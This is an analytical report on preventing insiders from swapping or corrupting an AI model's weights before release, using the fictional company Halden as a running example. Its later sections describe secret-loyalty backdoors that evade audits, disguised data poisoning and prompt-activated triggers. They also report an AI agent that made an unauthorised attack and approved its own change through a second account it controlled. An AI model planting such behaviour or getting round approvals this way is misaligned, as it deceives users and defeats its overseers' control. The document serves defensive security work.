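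If Halden's signers rebuilt the key like this for every release, whoever did the calculation could keep a copy. In threshold signing, each person uses their share to compute part of a signature, and software combines the parts without assembling the key. This is fairly easy for schemes such as Schnorr signatures, which use the private key only in multiplication and addition. ECDSA, which most of Sigstore relies on, also divides by a secret number, so the signers have to exchange more messages.

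A threshold signature works with existing software that expects one signature from one key, and Halden can replace a signer without changing its public key. But the signature doesn't show which signers took part. Three colluding signers could also rebuild the key and use it for years. Separate signatures are probably better for Halden, because an investigator can see whose keys approved a bad release.

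### Hardware keys and key ceremonies

Each signer should keep their key in a small hardware device that signs only when someone presses its button. Malware on a signer's laptop then can't copy the key or sign while the signer is away, though it can still send the device the wrong digest to sign.

A central hardware security module can enforce the quorum itself by refusing to sign until three people have presented their cards. This is convenient, but anyone who can reset the module's policy can bypass the signers. Halden would face the same problem if an automated workflow signed releases through Sigstore after three people clicked "approve", because an administrator who could change the approval rule could get a signature without their approval.

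A key is easiest to steal while somebody is creating it. Companies therefore create their most important keys in a key ceremony, a scripted event in front of witnesses. Halden's could go like this:

1. Halden gives the script to Tarn and other witnesses in advance.
2. The signers start a computer that has never been on a network, using software whose digest the witnesses have checked.
3. Each signer's device generates a private key internally and displays the matching public key.
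4. The witnesses record the five public keys and sign the list.
5. The signers seal the devices in numbered bags and lock them in separate safes.

A broken seal at the next ceremony will show everyone that somebody may have used the device. Sigstore's root of trust has five keyholders, who signed it in 2021 (Nesbitt, 2026, *Signing is for the bad days*). Opening five safes takes too long for everyday releases, so Halden needs other keys for those.

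### The Update Framework's roles

The Update Framework (TUF), a 2009 design for secure software updates, gives different tasks to different keys. Each role can have several keys and its own threshold. For Heron, the four main roles would be as follows.

| Role | What it signs | Where the keys are | What a thief could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys and thresholds for every role | Offline, in separate safes | With enough keys, replace all the others |
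| Targets | The digests of approved files | Offline | With enough keys, approve a false Heron |
| Snapshot | The version numbers of the current lists | Preferably offline | Offer outdated lists, if the thief also has the timestamp key |
| Timestamp | The digest of the latest snapshot, with a short expiry date | Online | Hide new releases for a while |

The snapshot and timestamp roles guard against outdated releases, which an ordinary signature doesn't do. Suppose Halden withdraws last year's Heron because of a serious flaw. Its signature is still valid, so an attacker who controls the download server could offer it to users as the current version. A TUF client records the version numbers it has seen and rejects anything older. The expiry dates also stop an attacker from hiding a new release indefinitely.

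An attacker who steals the timestamp key can keep users on old data by issuing new timestamps, but only until the snapshot expires. The Update Framework's *Roles and metadata* explains that the snapshot has its own expiry date, and the attacker can't renew it without the snapshot key. Nesbitt is therefore slightly too optimistic in writing that the attacker can't keep users on old data after the timestamps expire.

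The holders of the targets keys can delegate part of their authority and revoke it. For example, Halden could let its adapter team approve files in the adapter folder but not the base weights. Without delegation, every team that ships a small file might need a key that can also approve a new Heron.

Losing enough root keys is nearly irreparable. TUF's specification advises companies in that position to assume attackers have already installed malware on users' machines.

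TUF controls which files people accept, while the in-toto project, whose statements Halden uses for its evaluation records, can also control how those files are produced. A signed document called a layout lists the steps in a process and the keys allowed to sign for each one. As Nesbitt explains, a layout can require two independent parties to build the same thing and get matching output. If the 8-bit conversion is reproducible, Halden could apply this rule to it, so that one engineer's signature would not be enough to approve a converted copy.

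### An evaluator's countersignature

All five of Halden's signers are employees. The company could add an outside signer by having Tarn sign the digest of the model it tested and setting the release gate to require that signature. If three of Halden's signers share a manager, the risk is 5.1%. Also requiring Tarn's signature cuts that to about 0.26%, assuming Tarn independently has a 5% chance of being corrupt. Adding two more employees under the same manager as signers wouldn't reduce the 5.1% risk.

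The countersignature is useful only if Tarn determines the digest itself. Evaluators usually can't do this for closed models, which outsiders reach only through controlled interfaces, as RUSI's *Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026) explains. Tarn must therefore obtain the files, use an enclave that reports their digest, or send staff to Halden's premises to hash the files with their own software and run the tests there.

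Tarn should sign the 8-bit copy that Halden serves. Hashing it takes minutes, but testing takes weeks, and any further training makes the signature useless. A short set of tests on the final weights might add a day or two, and Tarn should specify in its signed statement which tests covered which digest.

Emergencies need a separate rule. Halden should not have to ask Tarn again before returning to a version Tarn has already signed, since this is often the fastest way to deal with a dangerous fault. For an urgent fix to the weights, the gate could allow a release without Tarn's signature for 72 hours, provided that Halden publishes each exception so that outsiders can see if they become routine.

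This arrangement also gives Tarn a veto, which it might be unable to use sensibly if it went bankrupt or lost its key. Accepting a signature from either of two evaluators would solve that problem, but Halden could then choose the more lenient one. It would be better to name a substitute in advance who signs only if Tarn is unavailable.

Halden also controls its own gate, so it could switch off the requirement. The countersignature is much harder to avoid if someone else also checks for it, such as the hosting company or the users' own software.

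### Watching the log

A transparency log helps people discover bad signatures, which a quorum is meant to prevent. FOSDEM's *Sigsum* (2025), a talk about a system for logging signatures, applies this method of discovery even when an attacker has stolen the signing key, controls the update servers and targets only a few users.

Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) warns that logs lose much of their benefit if nobody monitors new entries. Trail of Bits has been preparing Sigstore's monitoring program, rekor-monitor, for wider use. The program reports new entries that use a given identity. Developers can run it as an automated job on GitHub, and Trail of Bits suggests that the next step is a hosted service where people could subscribe to alerts through a web form. Sigstore's *Using rekor-monitor to Scan Your Transparency Logs* describes how an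 account's owner can also search older entries after a break-in to work out when the misuse began.

Suppose an engineer at Halden signs a modified Heron. The monitor finds a new log entry with Halden's identity and sends an alert. The entry looks normal because the identity and signature are genuine, so the person who gets the alert has to compare it with a list of releases that Halden meant to make. If the engineer can edit that list, or is the only person who gets the alerts, the log won't help Halden catch the release.

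Halden should therefore send alerts to a team that can't sign releases, and Tarn should run its own monitor. Tarn can check without any inside knowledge that every Heron digest in the log has a matching evaluation record, and it can ask Halden about any that doesn't.

Halden could also require an entry to be public for 24 hours before the gate accepts it. Otherwise the modified model might be answering users before anybody reads the alert. The delay would be a nuisance for urgent fixes, but it would hardly be noticeable for a release that had already spent several weeks in testing.

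### Making sure everyone sees the same log

Monitoring fails if the log's operator can show Tarn one history and a user another. *CTng* (Kong, 2026) describes this weakness in Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for website certificates, where a malicious log can keep parallel versions for different viewers. In Heron's case, the operator could show the false entry to a targeted user and leave it out of Tarn's version. Each version would have its own root hash, and every proof would be correct for that root.

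Witnesses are independent parties that prevent this by signing the log's checkpoints, its signed summaries. According to transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, a witness signs a new checkpoint only after checking that it is consistent with those it signed before. Suppose it last saw a log with four entries and the log now has eight:

1. The witness already has the root for the first four entries.
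2. The log supplies the combined digest of the four new ones.
3. The witness hashes the two together and compares the result with the new root.

If the operator had removed or altered an old entry, the results wouldn't match and the witness would refuse to sign.

One honest witness is enough to show that a log only ever grows, as long as users rely on that witness. To rule out parallel versions of the log, users and monitors can both require signatures from at least k of n witnesses. Any two groups of k witnesses share at least 2k − n members, and an honest witness won't sign both versions, so the log's operator needs at least 2k − n dishonest witnesses to get both signed. With 15 witnesses and a threshold of eight, one dishonest witness could be enough, because the operator could show each version to seven of the others. With a threshold of 12, the operator would need nine, but the log would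 stall if four witnesses were offline.

The existing network has 15 devices called ArmoredWitnesses, which volunteers around the world look after. The devices' hardware and software are open source, and anyone can rebuild the firmware. But transparency.dev acknowledges that one team, TrustFabric, operates them all and that the network would be stronger with more independent operators. With a single operator, the devices share a point of failure, much as five signers do when their laptops all use the same image.

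Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* announced the general availability of the new version of Sigstore's log, which did not yet include witnessing, and promised the feature "soon". Until a user's software requires witness signatures, the user has to trust the log's operator not to show different versions of the log to different people.

Witnesses also don't check whether an entry is legitimate. They would sign a checkpoint that included the engineer's false Heron, because adding an entry is a normal log operation. *Transparency Logs*, from transparency.dev, warns that people often do some of the necessary checks and assume they have done them all. Halden needs monitors to read the entries as well as witnesses to keep the log consistent.

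### Devices that refuse unlogged software

Software can check a transparency log on a user's behalf and refuse to use a server whose code isn't in it. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the best-known system that does this. Apple publishes the measurements of all the code on its AI servers in a transparency log. Before an iPhone sends a request, it checks the server's attestation and encrypts the request only to servers whose measurements match a logged release. An Apple engineer would therefore have to log a secret version before iPhones would send it requests.

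Apple also tries to prevent anyone from directing a particular person to a compromised server. An outside company's relay hides the user's internet address, and the request carries a credential that doesn't identify the user. The load balancer (the machine that distributes requests) therefore handles each request without information about who sent it. This would help Heron too, since random checks are least likely to catch a substitution that affects only a few chosen customers.

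Outsiders may have to wait to find out what a logged program does. Apple promised to publish each software image within 90 days of logging it or when relevant software updates become available, whichever is sooner. A harmful version could run for up to three months before researchers could inspect it, though Apple couldn't later deny having approved it.

A third-party observer monitors the checks on new servers, but Apple still holds the power to approve software, even for the servers it now uses at Google. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, write that the two companies built an open-source host stack for those servers so that outsiders can inspect the layer beneath Apple's software. Apple's design exposes its signing power but doesn't split it. Halden could do both by having the user's software require Tarn's signature as well as a log entry.

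*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a system for a public agency that uses a language model to help assess grant applications. When the agency adopts its policy, it signs a manifest with the digests of the approved model, scoring rules, prompt template and serving software, and puts it in a transparency log. An enclave later processes each application, and a verifier independent of the agency compares the enclave's measurements with the manifest. Because the manifest is logged first, a rejected applicant can check that the agency didn't change the rules after seeing the application.

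Bicakci points out that an agency has a conflict of interest if it maintains its own manifest, and would prefer a regulator, standards body or consortium to maintain it. That seems right, because the agency could otherwise openly approve a biased model, which would then pass every later check. Halden could similarly give Tarn or a regulator a say in any change to Heron's approved digest.

### What developers and standards have published

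Published security measures focus more on who can access a model's weights than on who can approve them for release. In May 2025, Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls as part of ASL-3, its stricter safeguards for its most capable models. The controls include two-party authorisation for access to weights, tighter procedures for changes, and limits on which programs employees' computers can run. In the accompanying report, Anthropic presents them as protection against theft by criminals and other non-state attackers. Its safety policy at the time included basic insider threats in the scope of ASL-3 but excluded sophisticated insiders.

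Controls against theft only partly protect against substitution. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights, which makes a very large model hard to steal. But someone who swaps the weights brings data in, or may just point a server at another checkpoint already in storage. Two-party authorisation would stop that person only if it covered changing and deploying weights as well as reading them.

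*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), whose first revision appeared in May, is the most demanding public standard. SL5 is the highest security level in a scheme that RAND proposed in 2024, and is meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. The chapter *Security Architecture* requires every system with direct access to the weights to be in an isolated network, where all code must pass testing and be signed before deployment. This would make it much harder to tamper with Heron's loader or conversion script. But signed code can still load the wrong weights, so a developer also needs a rule about who approves a checkpoint.

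Banerjee and Aarne come closest to stating such a rule. They want several people to authorise each deployment, and they want independent verification that the deployed model matches an authorised checkpoint. Logs should record who approved the deployment, what testing was done and how the model is supposed to behave. They leave open how many people should sign and whether any should come from outside the company. They also warn that many of their proposed security measures slow work down, which discourages companies from adopting them.

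No leading developer appears to have published a signing threshold for its model releases, a list of the roles that can approve a release, or a requirement for an outside evaluator's signature. Some may have strict internal rules, but their customers can't tell whether a release had five approvals or one. Halden could publish its threshold and the signers' public keys without revealing their names.

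Even less is public about internal deployments, in which a company's own staff use a model before or without releasing it. A gate at the public API doesn't cover these, although the model may have access to the company's code and research systems. IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use* notes this lack of visibility and recommends a risk report each time a developer deploys a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. Information about insider threats would go mainly to regulators, in confidence. If each report included the model's digest and the number of people who approved it, a regulator could check whether the model in use was the one described.

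Internal models may also weaken the quorum. The SL5 standard's *Threat Model* treats misaligned or compromised AI models as insider threats. If Halden's signers all let an AI agent check digests and prepare approvals on their laptops, the agent becomes another shared point of failure, and it might be running on the model they are supposed to approve. A signing device that needs a person to read its screen and press a button would keep the agent from signing alone.

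## What an insider with signing authority could still do

Suppose Halden adopts every control described so far. Three of its five signers must approve each release, Tarn countersigns the digest it tested, and a public log records every signature. The public servers attest the weights they load. Now suppose one of the signers, who is also an engineer there, wants people to use a harmful version of Heron. This person's options depend on where in the chain they act.

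### Before the evaluation

The signer's best chance is to corrupt Heron before anyone tests it, such as by adding harmful examples to the training data. Tarn then tests the corrupted weights, honest colleagues sign them and every server loads them, so all the digests match. Anyone who can alter the training data could do this without signing authority.

It succeeds only if the evaluation misses the harmful behaviour. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper, considers models trained to serve the interests of one party, called the principal, without telling users, operators or auditors. The paper's examples of principals include a hostile state and an executive at an AI company.

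*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, May 2026) described the first experimental models with a narrow loyalty of this kind. Lamerton and Roger fine-tuned versions of Qwen-2.5, an open-weight model, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights. They trained each model to encourage users with extreme views to act on them, even violently, if doing so would benefit a certain politician, and to behave normally otherwise.

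All three versions showed the harmful behaviour in about 70% of test conversations that met the condition. They showed it in at most 2.5% of similar conversations without the extreme views, and in at most 1% of those about a different politician. On ordinary chats, their predictions barely differed from the original model's.

About 65% of these models' training data was poisoned, which any reviewer would notice. Lamerton and Roger therefore trained three more 7-billion-weight models on poisoned data diluted with ordinary conversations.

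| Poisoned share of training data | Harmful behaviour when the condition was met | Best result from scripted audits that knew the politician | Transcripts the data monitor rated most concerning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 61.5% | 3% | 7, of which 5 poisoned |
| 6.25% | 64.5% | 3% | 5, of which 3 poisoned |
| 3.125% | 55.5% | 0% | 3, of which 1 poisoned |

The differences in harmful behaviour are within sampling error, so dilution didn't clearly weaken the attack. The experiment shows that an attacker can hide the same poison in a larger dataset. But each model saw poisoned examples about 48,000 times and only the amount of ordinary data changed, so the experiment didn't test whether less poison would be enough.

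Lamerton and Roger audited the models with five scripted techniques, such as asking the model about its loyalty or writing the start of its answer for it. The audits detected nothing in any test when auditors knew only that the model might have a secret loyalty, or when they also knew which condition activated it. When auditors knew which politician was involved but not the condition, the best technique worked in 17% of attempts on the main models.

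Petri, an automated auditing agent, couldn't reliably distinguish the trained models from untrained ones unless it was told which politician was involved. Even when it was told both the politician and the condition, the results were hard to interpret. It drew out the behaviour in 40% to 50% of audits of the main models, but the smallest untrained model also gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its audits.

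Tarn would know only that somebody might have planted something. It could try many combinations of principal and condition, but testing 200 possible principals under 50 conditions, with 20 conversations for each pair, would take 200,000 conversations. Access to the weights might help. Lamerton and Roger tested only methods based on a model's answers, but they cite earlier work in which researchers detected planted backdoors using simple measurements of a model's internal activity.

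Checking the training data worked better. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated 100 random transcripts from each dataset for how concerning they were, and at least one poisoned transcript got the top rating at every level of dilution. Lamerton and Roger argue that one flagged transcript is enough to start an investigation. That seems right, but the numbers are tiny, and the result at 3.125% depends on a single transcript. A random sample of 100 from the 12.5% dataset would contain about twelve poisoned transcripts, so the monitor probably gave its top rating to fewer than half of them.

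A more careful attacker could also disguise the poisoned data. Banerjee and Aarne describe a method called Phantom Transfer, in which an AI monitor fails to filter out the poisoned examples even when given an exact description of the attack. With another method, neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour appears in the data.

Simple backdoors may need very little poisoned data. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which 250 documents were enough to backdoor models with up to 13 billion weights. They calculate that if a filter caught 99.9% of poisoned text, an attacker could still get 250 documents through by poisoning 0.00029% of a very large training set. This assumes that the filter misses poisoned text at random and that 250 documents would also be enough for a much larger model, which nobody has shown.

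Companies may be tempted to cut back on data reviews that find nothing. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, updated in October 2026, describes a process that checked a representative sample of post-training data and rewards against Claude's constitution. Anthropic no longer runs it routinely because it found nothing that existing reviews weren't already catching. That is reasonable for a process meant to check alignment with the constitution, but the result is weak evidence that no insider has planted anything, because a sample can easily miss a few hundred poisoned examples among millions.

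### Keeping and replaying the training run

The signer's tampering leaves traces in the training data, the access logs and the saved checkpoints. Halden can make these records more useful by keeping them where the signer can't edit them.

Halden saved Heron's weights every hundred steps. Keeping all 482 checkpoints up to step 48,200 takes about 67 terabytes, which a company of its size can afford. If somebody discovers harmful behaviour after launch, investigators can test the middle checkpoint, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. Nine tests would find the hundred steps in which the behaviour appeared, provided it persisted from then on. Investigators could then examine the data from those steps.

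Banerjee and Aarne would go further and store a snapshot at every step, but they concede that this would probably create a storage bottleneck. Storing Heron's weights alone at every step would take 6.7 petabytes.

Checkpoints show how the model changed but not whether the recorded data caused the change. An auditor can check that by rerunning part of the training. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, describe a system for customers who pay another company to fine-tune a model:

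1. At each step, the company records digests of the training state and the data it used, along with figures such as the model's error. Every few steps it saves a full checkpoint, including the state of the random number generator.
2. When training ends, the company seals the records so that it can't change them unnoticed.
3. The auditor picks steps at random, restores the checkpoint before each one and repeats the training up to that step.
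4. The results must match the records bit for bit.

In one test, the researchers trained a 7-billion-weight model for 100 steps, falsified two records and skipped one update. An audit of ten random steps caught one of the false records and stopped there. The audit took 145 seconds, compared with 363 for the training. Separate, targeted checks caught the other two tampered steps.

The chance that an audit picks a bad step depends on how many steps the attacker tampered with. If an auditor checks ten of 200 steps, the chance of picking a single bad step is 5%, and the chance of picking at least one of ten is 41%. Xia and colleagues tried to improve these odds by concentrating checks on steps with unusual error or unusually large updates. In two tests with altered learning rates, this cut the median audit time needed for the same odds by 49% and 67%. It made the audit 38% longer for skipped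 updates, which didn't stand out. They decided how many steps to check using knowledge of the attacks that a real auditor wouldn't have.

Replay would work well against an attack like Lamerton and Roger's. They trained in batches of eight conversations, so even if only 3.125% of conversations were poisoned, about 22% of steps would include at least one. Ten random checks would include at least one such step 92% of the time. If the poison wasn't in the declared dataset, an auditor who compared the checked batches with that dataset would find it. The *ReplayAudit* prototype doesn't yet do this comparison. But 250 poisoned documents would touch at most 250 of Heron's 48,200 steps, and ten random checks would include one of those steps only about 5% of the time.

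A developer can make every training step checkable. In *Open-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) released a model with 1.6 billion weights, all its pretraining data, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a hash for each step. Their software performs each calculation in a fixed order, so a step gives exactly the same bits on an NVIDIA GPU, an Apple computer or an ordinary processor. Many volunteers can each certify a few steps, so nobody has to repeat the whole run. The main drawback is that training was about five times slower than with optimised standard software.

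*ReplayAudit* requires less computation, but the auditor must use the same type of hardware and software as the original run. On models with 7 billion weights, recording the training in a repeatable form added 13% to 50% to the running time. Halden could reasonably accept this increase for Heron's post-training, which is much shorter than pretraining. An insider also has the greatest advantage in post-training, because most of its data comes from private sources and probably gets less vetting, according to Banerjee and Aarne.

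Neither method deals with poison in the declared data. If the signer adds harmful examples to that dataset before training starts, a perfect replay produces the same harmful Heron. Xia and colleagues explicitly exclude this case. Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that their audit doesn't remove a model's biases, though auditors know exactly which data to search for them.

Outsiders should hold some of this evidence because the signer, or the signer's boss, might be able to delete it. The digests of all 482 checkpoints fit in about 15 kilobytes, so Tarn could keep a copy. That copy would expose a replaced checkpoint but couldn't be used to restore a deleted one. To allow recovery, an independent company could store a few complete checkpoints in encrypted form, with the key split so that neither it nor Halden could open them alone. Each extra copy gives thieves another target, so Halden would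 probably want to store only checkpoints from the start and end of each training stage.

### Approving the wrong files or software

Under Halden's quorum, a signer can't approve an untested checkpoint alone. They would have to mislead two colleagues, most easily by presenting the checkpoint as a routine conversion of the tested model. The signature, the log entry and the servers' reports would then all contain the same new digest.

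The signer would leave a public log entry for the digest of weights that nobody had evaluated, and a conversion record that doesn't match the result when someone repeats the conversion. Halden's gate should therefore accept a conversion record in place of new tests only if a second party has reproduced the result.

The signer could also try to change what counts as approved software. Someone who controls the list of reference values could add a loader that accepts other weights, and the servers would then produce genuine reports of an approved program. Someone who controls the key-release policy has similar power. Reference values change with every software update, so colleagues may approve an edit to the list without much thought.

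Changing either list should require the same quorum and public log entry as changing the weights, and Tarn should rebuild each new loader before it goes on the list. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) describes a similar problem in ordinary software. When developers on GitHub have to use a shared build process that they can't edit, they can no longer corrupt their own builds, but whoever controls the shared process can.

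### Changing the service around the model

A signer who leaves the weights alone can still change parts of the service that nobody measures. Banerjee and Aarne note that a malicious system prompt could contain the password for a backdoor. An insider could plant a dormant backdoor during training and activate it through the prompt after launch, when Tarn has finished its tests. If the prompt isn't measured, the only trace may be an entry in Halden's own configuration history. Halden should measure every component that can alter a request or an answer, and prevent unmeasured ones from interacting with the model.

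It would be even simpler for an insider to send some users' requests to servers outside the attested group. The attested servers would continue to produce correct reports. Software that refuses to send a request without a valid report would stop this. People who use Heron through an ordinary web page don't have such software, so Halden would have to look for discrepancies in its routing records, such as more answers delivered than the attested servers produced.

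Anthropic has started to build internal checks of this kind. Its October update describes a prototype that tests whether a particular set of weights produced the responses from its live systems. While developing it, the company began signing all its internal token traffic, which has already exposed one very rare and harmless fault. Such a check could catch an engineer who diverts traffic, unless the engineer also controls the check. Anthropic hasn't announced a way for customers to use it.

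Emergency exceptions give an insider an excuse to skip the tests. Suppose Heron develops a real fault and the signer submits a fix that also contains other changes. The gate lets it through for 72 hours without Tarn's signature. The exception is public, but the harm may be done before anyone examines the new weights. Halden can reduce the risk by normally rolling back to a tested version instead, and by requiring someone other than the fix's author to declare the emergency. Tarn should then test the exact weights that ran, even if Halden has already withdrawn them.

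Internal deployment may be the most valuable target, because the public release gate doesn't cover it. thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's August 2026 report refers to two internal models, one somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5. The report also discusses a case where unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources.

A corrupted internal model could help corrupt its successor, which would then go through the public release process with valid signatures. The pathways Anthropic assessed in its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview include a model poisoning future models' training data and a lasting rogue internal deployment. Halden should put the same gate in front of its research cluster. It should also regularly compare the jobs running on its chips with a list of approved digests, since an unlisted model has to use computing power somewhere.

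| What the insider does | What still checks out | Trace | Control most likely to catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupts the model before evaluation | Every digest, signature and hardware report | Training data and old checkpoints | Data review, replay and tests of the model's internals |
| Gets colleagues to sign another checkpoint | The signature and the server's digest | A logged digest with no evaluation record | A gate that requires the record |
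| Passes it off as a conversion | The same, plus a signed conversion record | A conversion that others can't repeat | An independent rerun, or new tests |
| Changes reference values or key policy | The hardware report | The history of the list or policy | A quorum for edits, and outside rebuilds |
| Changes unmeasured configuration | The weights and measured software | Internal configuration history | Measuring every component |
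| Diverts users to unattested servers | Reports from the attested servers | Routing records | User software that requires a report |
| Abuses an emergency exception | Halden's own signatures | The published exception | A tested fallback, and tests afterwards |
| Deploys a model internally | Everything about the public service | Computing and access logs | A gate on internal machines |

### Insiders who run the controls

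Several of these controls depend on the insider being unable to change the rules, but a chief executive might be able to. Banerjee and Aarne argue that senior leaders can present unusual access as a business need and influence the reviews that should catch them. They cite Theranos, Volkswagen and Enron as examples of what can happen when power is concentrated without accountability.

Halden's quorum works poorly against someone who appoints the signers. An executive could replace two reluctant ones before a release, or tell all five that a regulator has already approved the change. Neither requires technical skill, and every signature would be valid.

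Insiders at AI companies may also face unusual temptations. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports that a deployed frontier model systematically consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This makes it harder to dismiss the concern that an insider could plant a secret loyalty, though it doesn't prove that anyone did.

*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* recommends "zero-trust governance for pipeline access, including for executives". Under that rule, nobody would get access to the training data or the signing system through seniority alone. Halden's chief executive has no everyday need to edit either, so removing the access should disrupt little. To change either one, the executive would then have to order someone else to do it, and that person could refuse or report the order.

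Someone outside the executive's control also has to notice when the rules change. Halden could send its access logs to Tarn as it creates them, and require a week's public notice before any change of signers. Contracts with customers or a regulator could require Tarn's agreement before Halden removes the countersignature. Tarn's independence matters because an executive who can cancel its contract has considerable influence over it.

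Telling staff which controls should be in place makes it harder for an insider to override them quietly, because employees can report a missing safeguard only if they know it should exist. Anthropic redacts parts of its public safety roadmap but gives the full version to all full-time employees, its board and the trust that helps oversee the company.

Junior staff need attention too, even though executives have more authority. Banerjee and Aarne point out that the engineers who handle training data and weights have direct access and attract less notice.

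### AI agents with signing credentials

AI agents already write code and run jobs at AI companies, so someone will be tempted to let one approve routine releases. Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* treats a model with authorised access much like an employee who might misuse that access.

A recent incident shows why giving two agents separate accounts isn't enough. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that one of Anthropic's agents attempted an unauthorised attack on an open-source project and used a second account it controlled to approve its own change. Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" mainly because of this incident, though it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low".

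A quorum that counts accounts would have accepted both approvals. Even two separate agents may offer little protection if they are copies of one model, because an input that misleads one will often mislead the other, and any loyalty planted in the model would be present in both. An agent also can't be imprisoned, and Banerjee and Aarne list retraining or decommissioning as the consequences instead.

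Even without the power to approve a release, Halden's agents can compute digests, compare them with evaluation records and prepare a statement for people to sign. If Halden wants an agent to sign its own test results, the agent should have a separate key that the release gate doesn't count towards the quorum. The key should expire quickly, and the log should identify the signer as an agent and record the digest of the model it runs on.

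Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical AI development work by January 2027, and to use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by human and AI insiders. Using AI is probably the only practical way to read so many records. But if the monitor and the agents it watches run on the same compromised model, the monitor may ignore the behaviour it should report. For some of this monitoring, Halden could use another company's model or an older model of its own, trained before the suspected tampering.

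### Whether signing only moves the attack

Some researchers think alignment audits depend on protection against weight swaps. If an insider can replace Heron after Tarn's audit, a better audit doesn't help, because the insider never has to submit the harmful model to it. A sceptic replies that an insider who can't swap the weights will corrupt the training instead, and Halden will then sign the corrupted model.

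Two recent attacks on ordinary software support the sceptic, because the signatures on the malicious packages were accurate even though the process that produced them had been compromised. In May 2026, attackers got malicious code into the release process of TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. According to SLSA, they published 84 malicious packages with valid signed statements that named the correct source and build process. In June, attackers used a Red Hat employee's account to bypass code review and publish at least 32 malicious packages. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that these also had valid build records.

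A sceptic can point out that a simple backdoor takes little training data. As a comparison for their work on secret loyalty in models, Lamerton and Roger trained a model to give a fixed response to a fixed phrase. It did so every time after fewer than 900 training examples.

But an insider who has to corrupt the model in training, rather than swap it after the tests, gives up several advantages. A swapped-in model can appear after the tests and disappear a day later. Harmful behaviour added in training has to survive the rest of training and go unnoticed by every evaluator. The corrupted model also goes to everyone, so any customer or researcher might stumble on the behaviour, and Halden will still have the exact weights when better audits become available. Lamerton and Roger used about 60,000 conversations to train a model to have a loyalty that had to stay hidden, and the loyalty still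 appeared only 70% of the time.

Upstream defences can still help against software attacks like these. SLSA argues that a build system with proper isolation between jobs would have blocked the attackers' route into TanStack. The malicious packages also came from build runs marked as failed, so an alert for packages published by failed runs would have caught them within minutes. Independent rebuilding adds protection because outsiders build from the same source on their own machines, without the compromised process. The closest equivalent for a model is replaying Heron's training, though that is much more expensive.

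The view that audits depend on preventing swaps also has a weakness, because it assumes the audits are worth protecting. Lamerton and Roger's auditors found nothing when they didn't know the principal. If Tarn's audits are no better, signing would ensure that users get the audited model, but Tarn would still know little about it on this point. Tarn's ordinary test results, such as Heron's refusal rate, would still be worth protecting, and they are more useful when everyone knows which weights they describe.

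On balance, signing and attestation still help, though the sceptic is right that an insider could poison the model instead of swapping the weights. How much they help is uncertain, because nobody appears to have published a comparison of how hard the two attacks would be at a leading developer. Banerjee and Aarne want the US government to organise exercises in which security companies try to poison frontier models. If the same teams also attempted a swap, the exercises could provide that comparison.

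Halden should sign first, because signing takes little effort and a swap is probably the easier attack. It should then secure the post-training data, where one engineer can currently do the most damage with the least chance of discovery. It could require two people to approve each change to that data, and it could log the dataset's digest before training starts.
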